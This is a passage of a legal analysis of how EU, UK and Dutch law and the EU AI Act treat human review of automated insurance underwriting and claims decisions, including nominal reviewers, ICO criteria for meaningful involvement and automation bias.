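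Section 37 allows these decisions to use health data if protective measures are in place. A court could ask whether faster payment of private medical bills is a substantial enough public interest to justify this. In SCHUFA, the CJEU examined section 31 of the same act, which concerns credit scores, and limited what countries may do under this exception. According to Thomas Helbing's summary, a national law may not settle the balance between the parties' interests in advance. Section 37 seems easier to defend than a general permission for scoring, because it covers only full approvals and the application of fixed fees, and gives patients a right to human intervention when they get less than they claimed.

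German legislators allow the most automation where a mistake is least likely to harm the person affected or is easiest to check. California's SB 1120 makes a similar distinction between approvals and medical denials.

### Whether a nominal reviewer removes the protection

Article 22 gives insurers an awkward incentive to involve an underwriter in automated refusals. An insurer that lets software refuse applicants by itself needs an exception and usually has to offer human intervention. Neither requirement applies if an underwriter has a real part in the decision, even though the applicant then depends on that underwriter and the law does not require the underwriter to be competent.

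This gives the insurer a reason to employ a nominal reviewer. An underwriter who spends 40 seconds on each refusal can confirm 1,000 of them in about 11 hours, for less than two days' salary. The insurer could then argue that none of the 1,000 applicants has a right to human intervention or to the explanation required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. If a court agreed, those applicants would be worse off than if there had been no reviewer, because they would at least have had the right to ask for one.

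The refused applicant has a strong argument under SCHUFA if the vendor's score effectively decides the case. The score is then itself an automated decision, and the underwriter's later confirmation doesn't change that. He also has an argument under the Uber ruling, because a court that finds the review merely symbolic can treat the refusal itself as solely automated. He could use both arguments, and on the facts of his case he would have a good chance of winning.

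Neither ruling helps much when the human review is mediocre rather than nominal. Suppose the underwriter spends four minutes on each file, reads the application form but not the medical records, and overrules 12% of the recommendations. Her review is more than symbolic, and the score does not almost always lead to a refusal, so her employer could plausibly say that Article 22 does not apply. If the employer is right, the applicant would have no right under Article 22 to a more careful review, even though the underwriter would never notice that the court record belonged to another man.

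Biber, a legal scholar who examines SCHUFA and the Amsterdam cases together, argues that automated decision-making requires meaningful human participation, which would amount to a duty to review well. Article 22 instead restricts decisions made without a person and sets few standards for how well a person must review them. Courts can raise the minimum by refusing to count symbolic reviewers, but any decision with more human involvement than that minimum falls outside the article entirely. Legislators could close this gap by giving people the same safeguards whenever software strongly influences an adverse decision, regardless of who signs it.

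The applicant also lacks the facts he needs to show that Article 22 applies. He knows that he was refused, but not that the underwriter took 40 seconds or that she agrees with the software 99% of the time. He may be entitled to an explanation only if Article 22 applies. A data protection authority can get around this problem by demanding the insurer's records, but somebody has to bring the case to its attention.

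### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data and privacy laws. A February draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, shows the Commission's wording. It would allow solely automated decisions "only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

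European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions (EDRi, 2026). The criticism has some force, because courts may read exceptions to a right more narrowly than conditions for a permission. But the proposal's "only where" wording still rules out every decision that does not meet a condition, and the present wording has worked as a prohibition since SCHUFA, rather than as a right that people must claim.

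Another part of the proposal, which could matter more to insurers, would allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". Today, an applicant can argue that the insurer did not need to let software decide because it employs underwriters. Under the new wording, that argument would no longer defeat the contract exception. Under the accompanying explanation, a company with several equally effective automated systems should use the least intrusive one, so a court would compare the software with other software instead of with a person.

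The member states have changed their position during the negotiations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their first compromise because it appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) restored the wording that frames Article 22 as a right and repeated the safeguards, including human intervention. However, it seems to have kept the new rule on necessity. If so, the draft kept the form of the prohibition but made the exception most useful to insurers easier to satisfy.

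The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. It is unclear whether the agreed text kept the May wording of Article 22. Coverage has concentrated on other parts of the package. For example, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) discusses personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but not automated decisions.

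The European Parliament still has to adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, and Rudl expects Parliament's position in February. The current Article 22 remains in force until Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

The change to the necessity rule would let more insurers lawfully refuse applicants by software alone, at least where the decision uses no health data. It would also give insurers less reason to employ a nominal reviewer to avoid Article 22. A refused applicant might lose a 40-second review by an underwriter but gain the right to have someone reconsider his file on request. That would be an improvement only if he used the right and the second reviewer had more material to consider than the first.

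## How UK law and data protection authorities define meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and has already changed Article 22 more than the EU's governments propose to. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces the article with Articles 22A to 22D. Part of the section took effect when the Act became law in June 2025, and the rest followed on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles are not retroactive. An applicant whom an insurer refused in January 2026 would therefore still rely on the old Article 22.

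### The statutory definition

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The previous article used the word "solely" without defining it. The rules still cover only significant decisions, meaning those with a legal or similarly significant effect.

Parliament did not define "meaningful", but anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful has to consider one factor, how far the decision results from profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour). Parliament did not say which way this factor counts, and neither did the NAIC for its factor on human involvement. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives a reason for caution in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Profiling is often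 complex, so reviewers find it hard to explain or challenge the result. On that view, the factor counts against an insurer whose underwriter sees little except a vendor's score.

Section 80 also contains a much weaker test, only for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The refused applicant's underwriter has that opportunity on every file, whether or not she uses it. Parliament chose different words for insurers and other organisations, which suggests that a reviewer's power to overrule is not enough to make their review meaningful.

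Ministers can add detail through regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. They could declare that a certain kind of review does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

### Stricter rules for health data

An insurer that uses no sensitive data no longer needs one of the old exceptions to let software decide alone. It still needs a lawful basis for using personal data, which can be its own legitimate interests if the customer's interests do not outweigh them. (It can't use "recognised" legitimate interests, a separate list of pre-approved public purposes.) A car insurer could therefore let software refuse a driver without arguing that automation was necessary for the contract.

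In return, Article 22C requires four safeguards for every significant, solely automated decision. Three carry over from the old Article 22, including human intervention on request, and the fourth is providing information about the decision.

Life and health insurers have less freedom because health data belongs to the GDPR's special categories of sensitive data. If a significant decision relies even partly on such data, software may not make it alone unless the insurer meets one of two conditions:

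- The person has explicitly consented, and the decision rests entirely on data covered by that consent.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the use of the data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

The word "entirely" could make the first condition hard for a life insurer to meet. If an applicant consented to the use of his medical history but not to the vendor's use of court records and purchasing habits, the condition, read literally, would fail. The second condition is more promising because the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a provision for insurance purposes that includes underwriting and claims. But the insurer would still have to show a substantial public interest, and refusing applicants faster may not qualify.

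The refused applicant's insurer therefore can't simply remove the underwriter, as a car insurer might, so it has a stronger reason to argue that her 40-second review is meaningful.

### The 2018 European guidelines

The oldest detailed test comes from WP251, guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. WP251 requires human review to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. For example, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automated profiles to people without influencing the result.

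When the ICO summarised these tests in 2019, while still applying EU law, it added that reviewers must "weigh up" and "interpret" a recommendation. The guidelines set a similar standard for human intervention after an automated decision. As the ICO quoted them, they call for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new that the affected person supplies.

"All the relevant data" is a demanding standard for a life insurer because it would presumably include the applicant's medical history and the records behind the vendor's score, neither of which is on the underwriter's screen. The guidelines are vaguer about the reviewer and do not explain what makes her competent, how many files she can handle, or what protects her if she often disagrees with the software.

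In 2019 the ICO said that employers should not penalise reviewers for overriding a system, and it treated routine agreement with the system as a warning sign, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). A target like naviHealth's, for keeping patients' stays close to the algorithm's projections, would conflict with that advice.

### The ICO's five criteria

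The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. For human involvement to be meaningful, it says, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
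- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The involvement must also come before the company applies the decision to the person. People who design the system and staff who only enter the data do not count.

This means that only a person's review of the individual file before a refusal can stop that refusal from being solely automated. Insurers also use people in three other places, as underwriters who check a sample afterwards, staff who hear appeals and managers who set the threshold. Their work may be useful, but it doesn't have this effect.

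In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late several times, and a human resources manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager does not have to gather new evidence or ask the worker for an explanation. Reading the data may well be enough when it consists of a few arrival times. An insurer could cite this example to defend a quick review, but a vendor's score takes more work to check because it is a prediction made from many kinds of data.

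The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) also gives the example of an insurer that analyses drivers' social media posts, classifies the drivers as safe or unsafe and sets the premium from the resulting score. This is automated decision-making under the new articles if there is no meaningful human involvement. The ICO also lists the provision or denial of insurance among the factors that can make a decision significant.

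Prices are harder to classify because the same increase affects some drivers much more than others. The ICO advises companies to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people who face a significant effect. A car insurer rarely knows what each customer can afford, so under this advice it would have to offer the safeguards widely.

### When a reviewer only glances at the file

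The ICO's most useful evidence comes from its report on automated recruitment, whose *Meaningful human involvement* chapter describes employers who used software to score candidates. Most believed that the software only supported their managers' decisions. But the ICO found that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and that employers could not consistently show how they prevented overreliance when there were many applications.

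In one case study, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager can read everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated.

It contrasts her with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, has other material such as CVs, and then decides. This recruiter's involvement is meaningful even though software ranked the candidates first.

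The first manager resembles the refused applicant's underwriter, who also has the authority to disagree but rarely uses it. The manager is better placed in one respect, because she could have opened the candidates' answers. The case study also shows that access and training do not make a review meaningful if the reviewer doesn't use them.

The ICO assesses each decision separately, so one hiring process can include candidates who received a proper review and others who did not. To defend a refusal, an insurer would need evidence from the refused applicant's own file. It would not be enough to show that its underwriters read approved applications carefully or overruled the score for somebody else.

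The ICO lets employers either give every candidate a real review or make solely automated decisions with the safeguards, but the red candidates had neither a real review nor the safeguards.

### The Dutch authority's work

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), uses "meaningful human intervention" for a person's part in making the decision, which UK law calls involvement. The AP's *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced its guidance on the subject in July 2025, after a public consultation. One aim is to stop algorithms from unintentionally excluding or discriminating against people, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

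The consultation showed that basic terms were still unsettled. According to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), respondents asked what a "decision" is and when it significantly affects someone. They also asked for practical examples and for clarity about the legal status of the document under consultation. Some asked about human intervention after a solely automated decision.

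In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had already advised that public bodies may use software to select people for closer inspection, without a special law, if they meet three conditions. They must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand, reassess it periodically and have a person meaningfully assess each selected case. The authority later repeated this advice in a letter to the Dutch tax administration.

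This advice does not cover private insurers, but they use software similarly to pick out claims that may be fraudulent. If the software only decides which claims a handler investigates, people whose claims it does not select lose nothing, whereas the candidates whom the manager passed over in the ICO's hiring case lost the job. So an insurer can reasonably use software to direct its reviewers' attention, provided it does not refuse a claim because of a low score without a proper review.

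On 21 August 2026 the authority announced that it had also fined Uber €824.99 million over decisions that it found had no human involvement. Uber drivers were also the claimants in the Amsterdam judgments. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed.

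Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a person should have reviewed the decisions first, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). She and the ICO therefore agree that review has to come before the harm. But the authority treated Uber's decisions as fully automated, so the fine is little guide to how the authority would judge a reviewer who spent 40 seconds on each driver.

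### Which criteria are law

Only a few of these requirements are in the UK statute. The rest are a regulator's interpretation or advice, and the ICO's guidance is still a draft.

| Requirement | Status in the UK |
|---|---|
| A solely automated decision is one without meaningful human involvement | Law |
| Consider how far the decision relies on profiling | Law |
| Four safeguards for solely automated significant decisions | Law |
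| Extra conditions when the decision uses health data | Law |
| The involvement comes before the decision takes effect | The ICO's interpretation of the law, which it words as a duty |
| Authority, training and relevant data, applied to every decision | The ICO's draft criteria, which it words as advice |
| A record of how the person took part | The ICO's advice, though companies must be able to prove compliance |
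| No penalty for reviewers who disagree | The ICO's 2019 advice, not repeated in the five criteria |
| A minimum time or maximum caseload | None |

In its draft, the ICO discusses large workloads as a risk in recruitment but sets no limit on them. The draft gives no number that an insurer could use to judge whether a 40-second review is too short.

The Information Commission replaced the ICO and took over its functions on 30 September 2026. Before that, the ICO's *Technology* list of planned guidance had scheduled the final text for winter 2026. In mid-November, the Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which should carry more weight because courts must take such codes into account where relevant.

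The 2018 European guidelines and the Dutch guidance are also advice, so a court can adopt their tests, as the Amsterdam judges did when they asked whether Uber's reviewers were competent, or reach its own view of what the law requires.

### The dispute over the UK reform

The government called the change a "more permissive framework", as quoted in Wiggin's *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*. The case for it is that automated decisions can be faster and more consistent, and that a company can audit software's criteria more easily than the habits of many employees. The old rules also made companies fit each use into a narrow exception, even when the customer wanted an instant answer.

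Critics of the bill objected that it removed people's general right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. The bill kept that protection only for decisions using special category data. Critics also called it a missed opportunity to improve the safeguards, and warned that ministers could redefine the central concepts without a new Act.

The law's starting point has changed. Previously, a driver refused by software could object that no exception allowed the insurer to automate the decision. Now the software may usually decide, and the driver has to ask for a human review afterwards. If UK customers challenge decisions as rarely as American patients do, no one will review most refusals.

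Yet the safeguards may help the driver more than the old article did. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the insurer must explain its decision about him and how it affects him. When it issues the decision, it must also tell him how to challenge it. The explanation should include the factors that contributed to the decision and whether another company's data influenced it. The driver could learn about a mistaken court record without requesting his data.

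The person who reconsiders the refusal should have all the relevant data and original facts that the system used, along with the driver's evidence. The insurer has a month to respond, or up to three if the case is complex. This is a better review than the underwriter's 40-second one, but the driver may be without that insurer's cover while he waits.

These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the original decision, as under the EU's Article 22. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, so some people probably get neither a proper review nor the safeguards. Ministers could use the power that critics feared either to exclude nominal review from the definition of meaningful involvement or to include it.

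## Human oversight under the EU AI Act and European insurance guidance

Under data protection law, the refused applicant's rights depend partly on whether the underwriter's 40-second review was meaningful. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law covering all sectors of the economy, regulates the software that produced his score. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so people must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system while it is in use.

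### Which insurance systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, which includes the refused applicant's score. It doesn't cover software that prices car or home insurance, although a driver who can't afford compulsory cover may be unable to use their car.

Point 5(c) also doesn't cover claims decisions, because deciding whether to pay for something that has already happened is neither risk assessment nor pricing. A private health insurer in Europe could therefore run a system like Cigna's PxDx without the high-risk duties. A company that decides claims for a public health scheme may have those duties, since another entry in Annex III covers software that authorities, or firms acting for them, use to grant or deny essential benefits.

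The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. According to a newsletter by Lehtmets (2026), they discuss products from long-term care and personal pensions to car and home insurance. PensionsEurope (2026), a pension funds' association, wants the Commission to delete the reference to personal pensions because point 5(c) does not mention them. Writing for European actuaries, Hadjistyllis (2026) explains in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* that the guidelines will decide which life and health pricing models the rules cover.

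| Use of AI | High-risk under point 5(c)? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a life insurance applicant | Yes |
| Setting one person's health insurance premium | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Deciding a claim | No |
| Detecting fraud | Only as part of a system for life or health risk assessment or pricing |
| Extracting data from an applicant's medical reports | Possibly, if the extract materially influences the decision |

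The entry on fraud follows the law firm William Fry, which points out that the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) have no exclusion for fraud detection in life and health insurance, although there is one in credit scoring. The entry on medical reports is an inference from the same draft, which exempts a tool that only organises CVs in a database for recruiters, but not a preparatory tool whose output materially influences an individual case. A program that files medical reports is therefore probably exempt, but one that picks out the facts an underwriter will read probably isn't.

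Under the draft guidelines, human involvement has "no effect on the classification" because it does not change what the system is for. A developer can cite a person's role only to support an exemption, by showing that the software's task is narrow or preparatory, or merely improves work that someone has already completed. Software that profiles people can't use this exemption. The refused applicant's score is a profile, so the software that produces it stays high-risk whether the underwriter spends 40 seconds or an hour on his file. Under the NAIC bulletin, by contrast, her involvement could justify lighter controls.

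An insurer might have more success arguing that its score isn't AI. EIOPA quotes earlier Commission guidelines that exclude some uses of long-established methods, such as linear and logistic regression, from the Act's definition of an AI system. If generalized linear models are also excluded, European insurers already have roughly the exclusion that American life insurers failed to get from the NAIC. EIOPA adds that insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

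### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposal to reword Article 22 of the GDPR. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas gives the same date in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and confirms that it applies to systems for access to essential services, the part of Annex III that includes insurance.

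Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because under Article 111 the Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer could start using a score in November 2027 and have none of the oversight duties until the design changed significantly. Vendors update their scores, but it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change. The refused applicant's insurer already uses its score, so it has a reason to ask the vendor for small updates instead of a new version.

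### What the developer has to build

The amendment seems not to have changed the rule on oversight, since the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text updated to 27 July 2026, marks no change to it. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A vendor that sells scores to busy insurers could probably foresee that an underwriter might confirm nearly all of them.

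Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The developer can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows which data lowered a score. It can also specify a measure for the deployer (here, the insurer) to carry out, such as comparing the date of birth on a court record with the one on the application. The developer may use either type or both.

The system must then enable the people who oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

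- understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

The refused applicant's underwriter fully has the fourth ability. She lacks the first, because nobody has taught her how the vendor builds its score, and a one-line reason helps her little with the third. She probably can't stop the system, but a manager could, and the Act does not require one person to have all five abilities. It is harder to establish whether she is aware of automation bias.

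If the vendor offers a full breakdown of each score but the insurer leaves it off the reviewer's screen to save space, the vendor may have complied with Article 14. The insurer is then responsible for the reviewer's lack of information.

### What the insurer has to do

Article 26 requires the insurer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This covers more of the reviewer's position than the NAIC bulletin or Colorado's insurance regulation does. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the deployer's other tasks under the article include following the developer's instructions, carrying out the developer's oversight measures and suspending the system if a risk or malfunction arises.

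Legislators did not define "support," which is the least familiar word in that list and may be the most useful. It could mean only a manual and a telephone number, but an underwriter who must clear 100 files in 67 minutes plainly lacks the support she needs to question a score. A supervisor could use the word to object to the underwriter's workload without needing a fixed minimum review time. Authority could likewise mean more than the technical ability to override the software. If an insurer disciplined staff who departed from the software's predictions, as naviHealth allegedly threatened to do, their authority would be mainly nominal.

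The Act's employment rules could also help an underwriter who reviews algorithmic decisions. Annex III covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers, and the Commission counts output speed and the number of completed tasks as measures of performance. An insurer that used AI to rate underwriters on files per hour would be running a second high-risk system. A plain count of files is probably not AI and so would fall outside these rules, but it would do much the same damage to the quality of review.

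The insurer must ensure that input data is relevant and representative, but only where it controls that data. In the refused applicant's case, the vendor found the court record and attached it to the wrong man. The insurer could argue that it never controlled that input, but it is still responsible for assigning someone competent to notice the mistake.

Supervisors will be able to fine a company that breaches its duties as a deployer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For insurers, the supervisor will normally be the authority that already oversees their finances.

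### Why the Act does not require a review of each decision

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act require that people be able to intervene, but not that anyone examine a refusal before it reaches the applicant. An insurer could let software refuse everyone below a threshold while a trained team monitors refusal rates on a dashboard, with the power to reverse outcomes or switch the system off. If the oversight suited the risks, this could satisfy both articles even if no underwriter reviewed an individual application. Article 22 of the GDPR might separately prevent the insurer from doing this.

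The wording of Article 14 supports this reading. It describes automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations, which implies that other high-risk systems make decisions automatically. Legislators required review of individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and set no similar rule for insurance. Nobody may act on a biometric match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in policing and border control.

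A regulator could answer that oversight has to be effective and proportionate, and that only a person who reads the file can protect an applicant when it contains someone else's court record. A dashboard would miss such individual errors, as Colorado's outcome tests do. This argument is reasonable for life insurance, where a wrongful refusal is serious and underwriters can look at individual files. But it depends on a judgment about proportionality, which insurers can dispute.

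If the vendor's instructions require an underwriter to examine the evidence behind every recommended refusal, Article 26 obliges the insurer to follow them. But a vendor has little commercial reason to include this requirement, because a competitor could advertise a scoring tool that needs fewer staff.

### Logs, impact assessments and explanations

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that companies can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Logs of remote biometric identification must identify the people who verified each result, but the Act sets no such minimum content for insurance logs. A life insurer's log could therefore include every score without showing whether an underwriter looked at any of them.

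Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Insurers keep them with the other documents that financial services law requires. If an insurer deleted its logs after six months, an applicant who discovered the wrong court record after eight months could find the most useful evidence gone.

Life and health insurers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. The only other deployers with this duty are public bodies, providers of public services, and lenders that score individuals. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, the risks of harm to them, how the insurer will carry out human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. The insurer must then notify the authority of the results.

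This gives supervisors an account of how insurers plan to oversee every new score. No American insurance department receives such an account automatically. However, the account covers only the planned oversight. The refused applicant's insurer could write that a qualified underwriter confirms each refusal, and would have to update the assessment if that changed. It would not have to report later that the underwriter spends 40 seconds on a file or overrules 1% of the recommendations.

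The insurer must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist a decision about them. Article 86 also lets them ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

He keeps this right even when an underwriter is involved, and the insurer's answer could give him the facts he needs to invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. An insurer that described the score's role honestly would say that underwriters almost always follow it, which would support his argument under SCHUFA. Insurers will presumably prefer a vaguer answer, such as "the score was one factor that our underwriter considered", and courts will have to decide whether that is clear enough.

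The right to an explanation does not entitle the affected person to a new decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already give that person the same right.

### EIOPA's opinion on the remaining systems

Car insurance, home insurance and most claims fall under ordinary insurance law instead. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion interprets that law for AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. It draws mainly on Solvency II, the EU's law on insurers' finances and governance, and on the rules for designing and selling insurance products. It sets out no new requirements.

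Under the opinion, an insurer first assesses each system's possible impact on customers and on itself, and then chooses controls to match. Systems with minimal impact need very little oversight. The criteria for impact include the number of customers, the sensitivity of the data, whether the insurance is compulsory and how far the system can act autonomously.

The criterion on autonomy has the same weakness as the NAIC bulletin's factor on human involvement, because an insurer can argue for lighter controls on software whose denials a claims handler merely confirms. The Commission's draft guidelines rule out that argument for life and health insurance scores, but the opinion still allows it for car and home insurance. The other criteria partly offset this weakness, because compulsory car insurance would still count as high-impact.

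Most of what EIOPA writes about human oversight concerns roles in the company:

- The board is responsible for the overall use of AI and has to know enough about the uses and their risks.
- Compliance and audit staff check that those uses are lawful.
- The data protection officer checks the handling of personal data.
- Actuaries control the systems in their own field, such as those that affect underwriting policy.

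Insurers may also appoint an AI officer or a committee, and may outsource some oversight work but remain responsible for it. Staff should receive training suited to their roles so that they can oversee AI systems effectively, and their oversight should help find and reduce bias. EIOPA does not say what a claims handler should read before confirming a denial, or that she must be able to overrule the software.

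EIOPA suggests that insurers can increase human oversight where nobody can fully explain a system. This works for some claims, such as when software estimates the cost of a car repair from photographs and a claims handler can judge the damage from the same photographs. It makes less sense for a fraud score built from hundreds of data points, because a reviewer who can't find out what raised the score has little basis for checking it, and adding more reviewers would not change that.

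Customers should be able to ask how an AI system influenced a decision that materially affects them, and get an answer in simple language. EIOPA expects insurers' existing complaints procedures to be enough for redress and does not ask for a separate human reviewer.

The opinion calls for records of data and modelling methods that are detailed enough for someone to reproduce and trace the results. An annex gives 11 examples of records for higher-risk uses, from the reasons for using AI to the code and the performance measures. The examples cover the roles and training needs of staff who design and introduce a model, but not of those who review its output. An insurer could keep all 11 and still be unable to show why a handler denied a particular claim. The list is only illustrative and comes from a stakeholder group's 2021 report.

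The opinion's legal force is indirect, because EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) notes that insurers must comply with the framework their own supervisor applies under EU or national law. A supervisor would therefore need to show a breach of that framework to punish a careless review, much as an American insurance department would have to rely on the laws behind the NAIC bulletin.

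From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA plans to examine whether supervisors have become more consistent. The high-risk duties start a few months later.

### What EIOPA has done since

EIOPA's February 2026 survey of generative AI suggests that governance has improved but still trails use. Of the insurers surveyed, 49% had a dedicated AI policy, up from about a quarter in 2023. Because 65% already used generative AI, at least 16% did so without a dedicated policy, although more general policies may have covered some of them. Another 23% planned to adopt generative AI within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026).

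Petra Hielkema, who chairs EIOPA, welcomed the "strong human oversight" with which insurers were expanding their use of AI. The announcement includes no measure of that oversight, such as how often staff correct the software. The oversight may well be strong for internal tools still in trials, where an employee reads a draft before anyone relies on it, but that is weak evidence of how the same companies would review thousands of claims a month.

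EIOPA has since looked at how insurers sell their products. The law on insurance sales applies regardless of the technology used, which its supporters regarded as a strength. Lehtmets reports that EIOPA now sees gaps where chatbots and automated advice tools replace human advisers, because the rules do not fully fit automated advice. In July, EIOPA (2026) also joined the EU's banking and securities authorities in a statement on frontier AI models, but the statement concerns the security of computer systems, not the review of decisions.

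### The draft European standard on oversight

Technical standards, which the Commission has requested from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, should provide more detail on Article 14. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that companies will be able to use these standards to demonstrate compliance with the Act. They can also comply in other ways. Once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers.

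The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. The German standards institute DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. A separate draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. It is unclear when either will be final, but because the high-risk duties were postponed, there is about a year before they apply.

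DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring, according to its contents list. For a life insurer, these might mean checking a sample of past refusals, sending a file to an underwriter when two records conflict, and watching for a sudden rise in refusals. Review of every decision is not one of the three categories. The draft has clauses on the independence and competence of manual reviewers, but only in the part on remote biometric identification. So the standard seems to follow the Act in requiring that people be able to intervene.

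Other clauses could still help an overworked underwriter. One covers the time available to react, and another covers "overload and conflict", which the insurance texts from both sides of the Atlantic mostly leave out. But the standard is not specific to any sector, and DIN describes its main audience as the organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An insurer that only buys a score would mostly encounter the standard through the vendor's instructions.

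In the meantime, companies can turn to national guidance. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a practical guide to Article 14.

### Whether anyone can test awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal paper, questions how authorities could enforce a duty to make people aware of it. An underwriter can finish a training module, sign a form confirming that she knows about the bias, and then accept the next 99 recommendations. Her signature proves that she received the information, but not that she thinks about it when a low score appears on her screen, which an inspector cannot observe.

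The paper's other objection is that Article 14 places the duty on the developer, although automation bias also depends on task design and working conditions. A vendor can put a warning beside the score but cannot control whether the insurer allows 40 seconds or ten minutes for each file.

Authorities can arguably assess compliance with Article 14 without knowing what a reviewer was thinking, because it obliges the developer to supply a system that enables people to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. An inspector could check whether the system shows the evidence or only a score, whether the recommendation appears before the underwriter has formed a view, and whether disagreeing takes more clicks than agreeing. These checks are a workable test of the design, but an underwriter may still be inattentive when using a well-designed system.

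Another reply is to test behaviour instead of awareness. Suppose a vendor recruits 40 underwriters and gives each of them 50 files, five of which contain a wrong recommendation. Half see a warning about automation bias. If both groups catch two of the five errors on average, there is no sign that the warning helped, however aware the underwriters say they are. If the warned group catches four and the other group two, the vendor has some evidence that the warning works. The draft European standard evidently treats some such test as possible, because it has one clause on awareness of automation bias and a separate one on testing for it.

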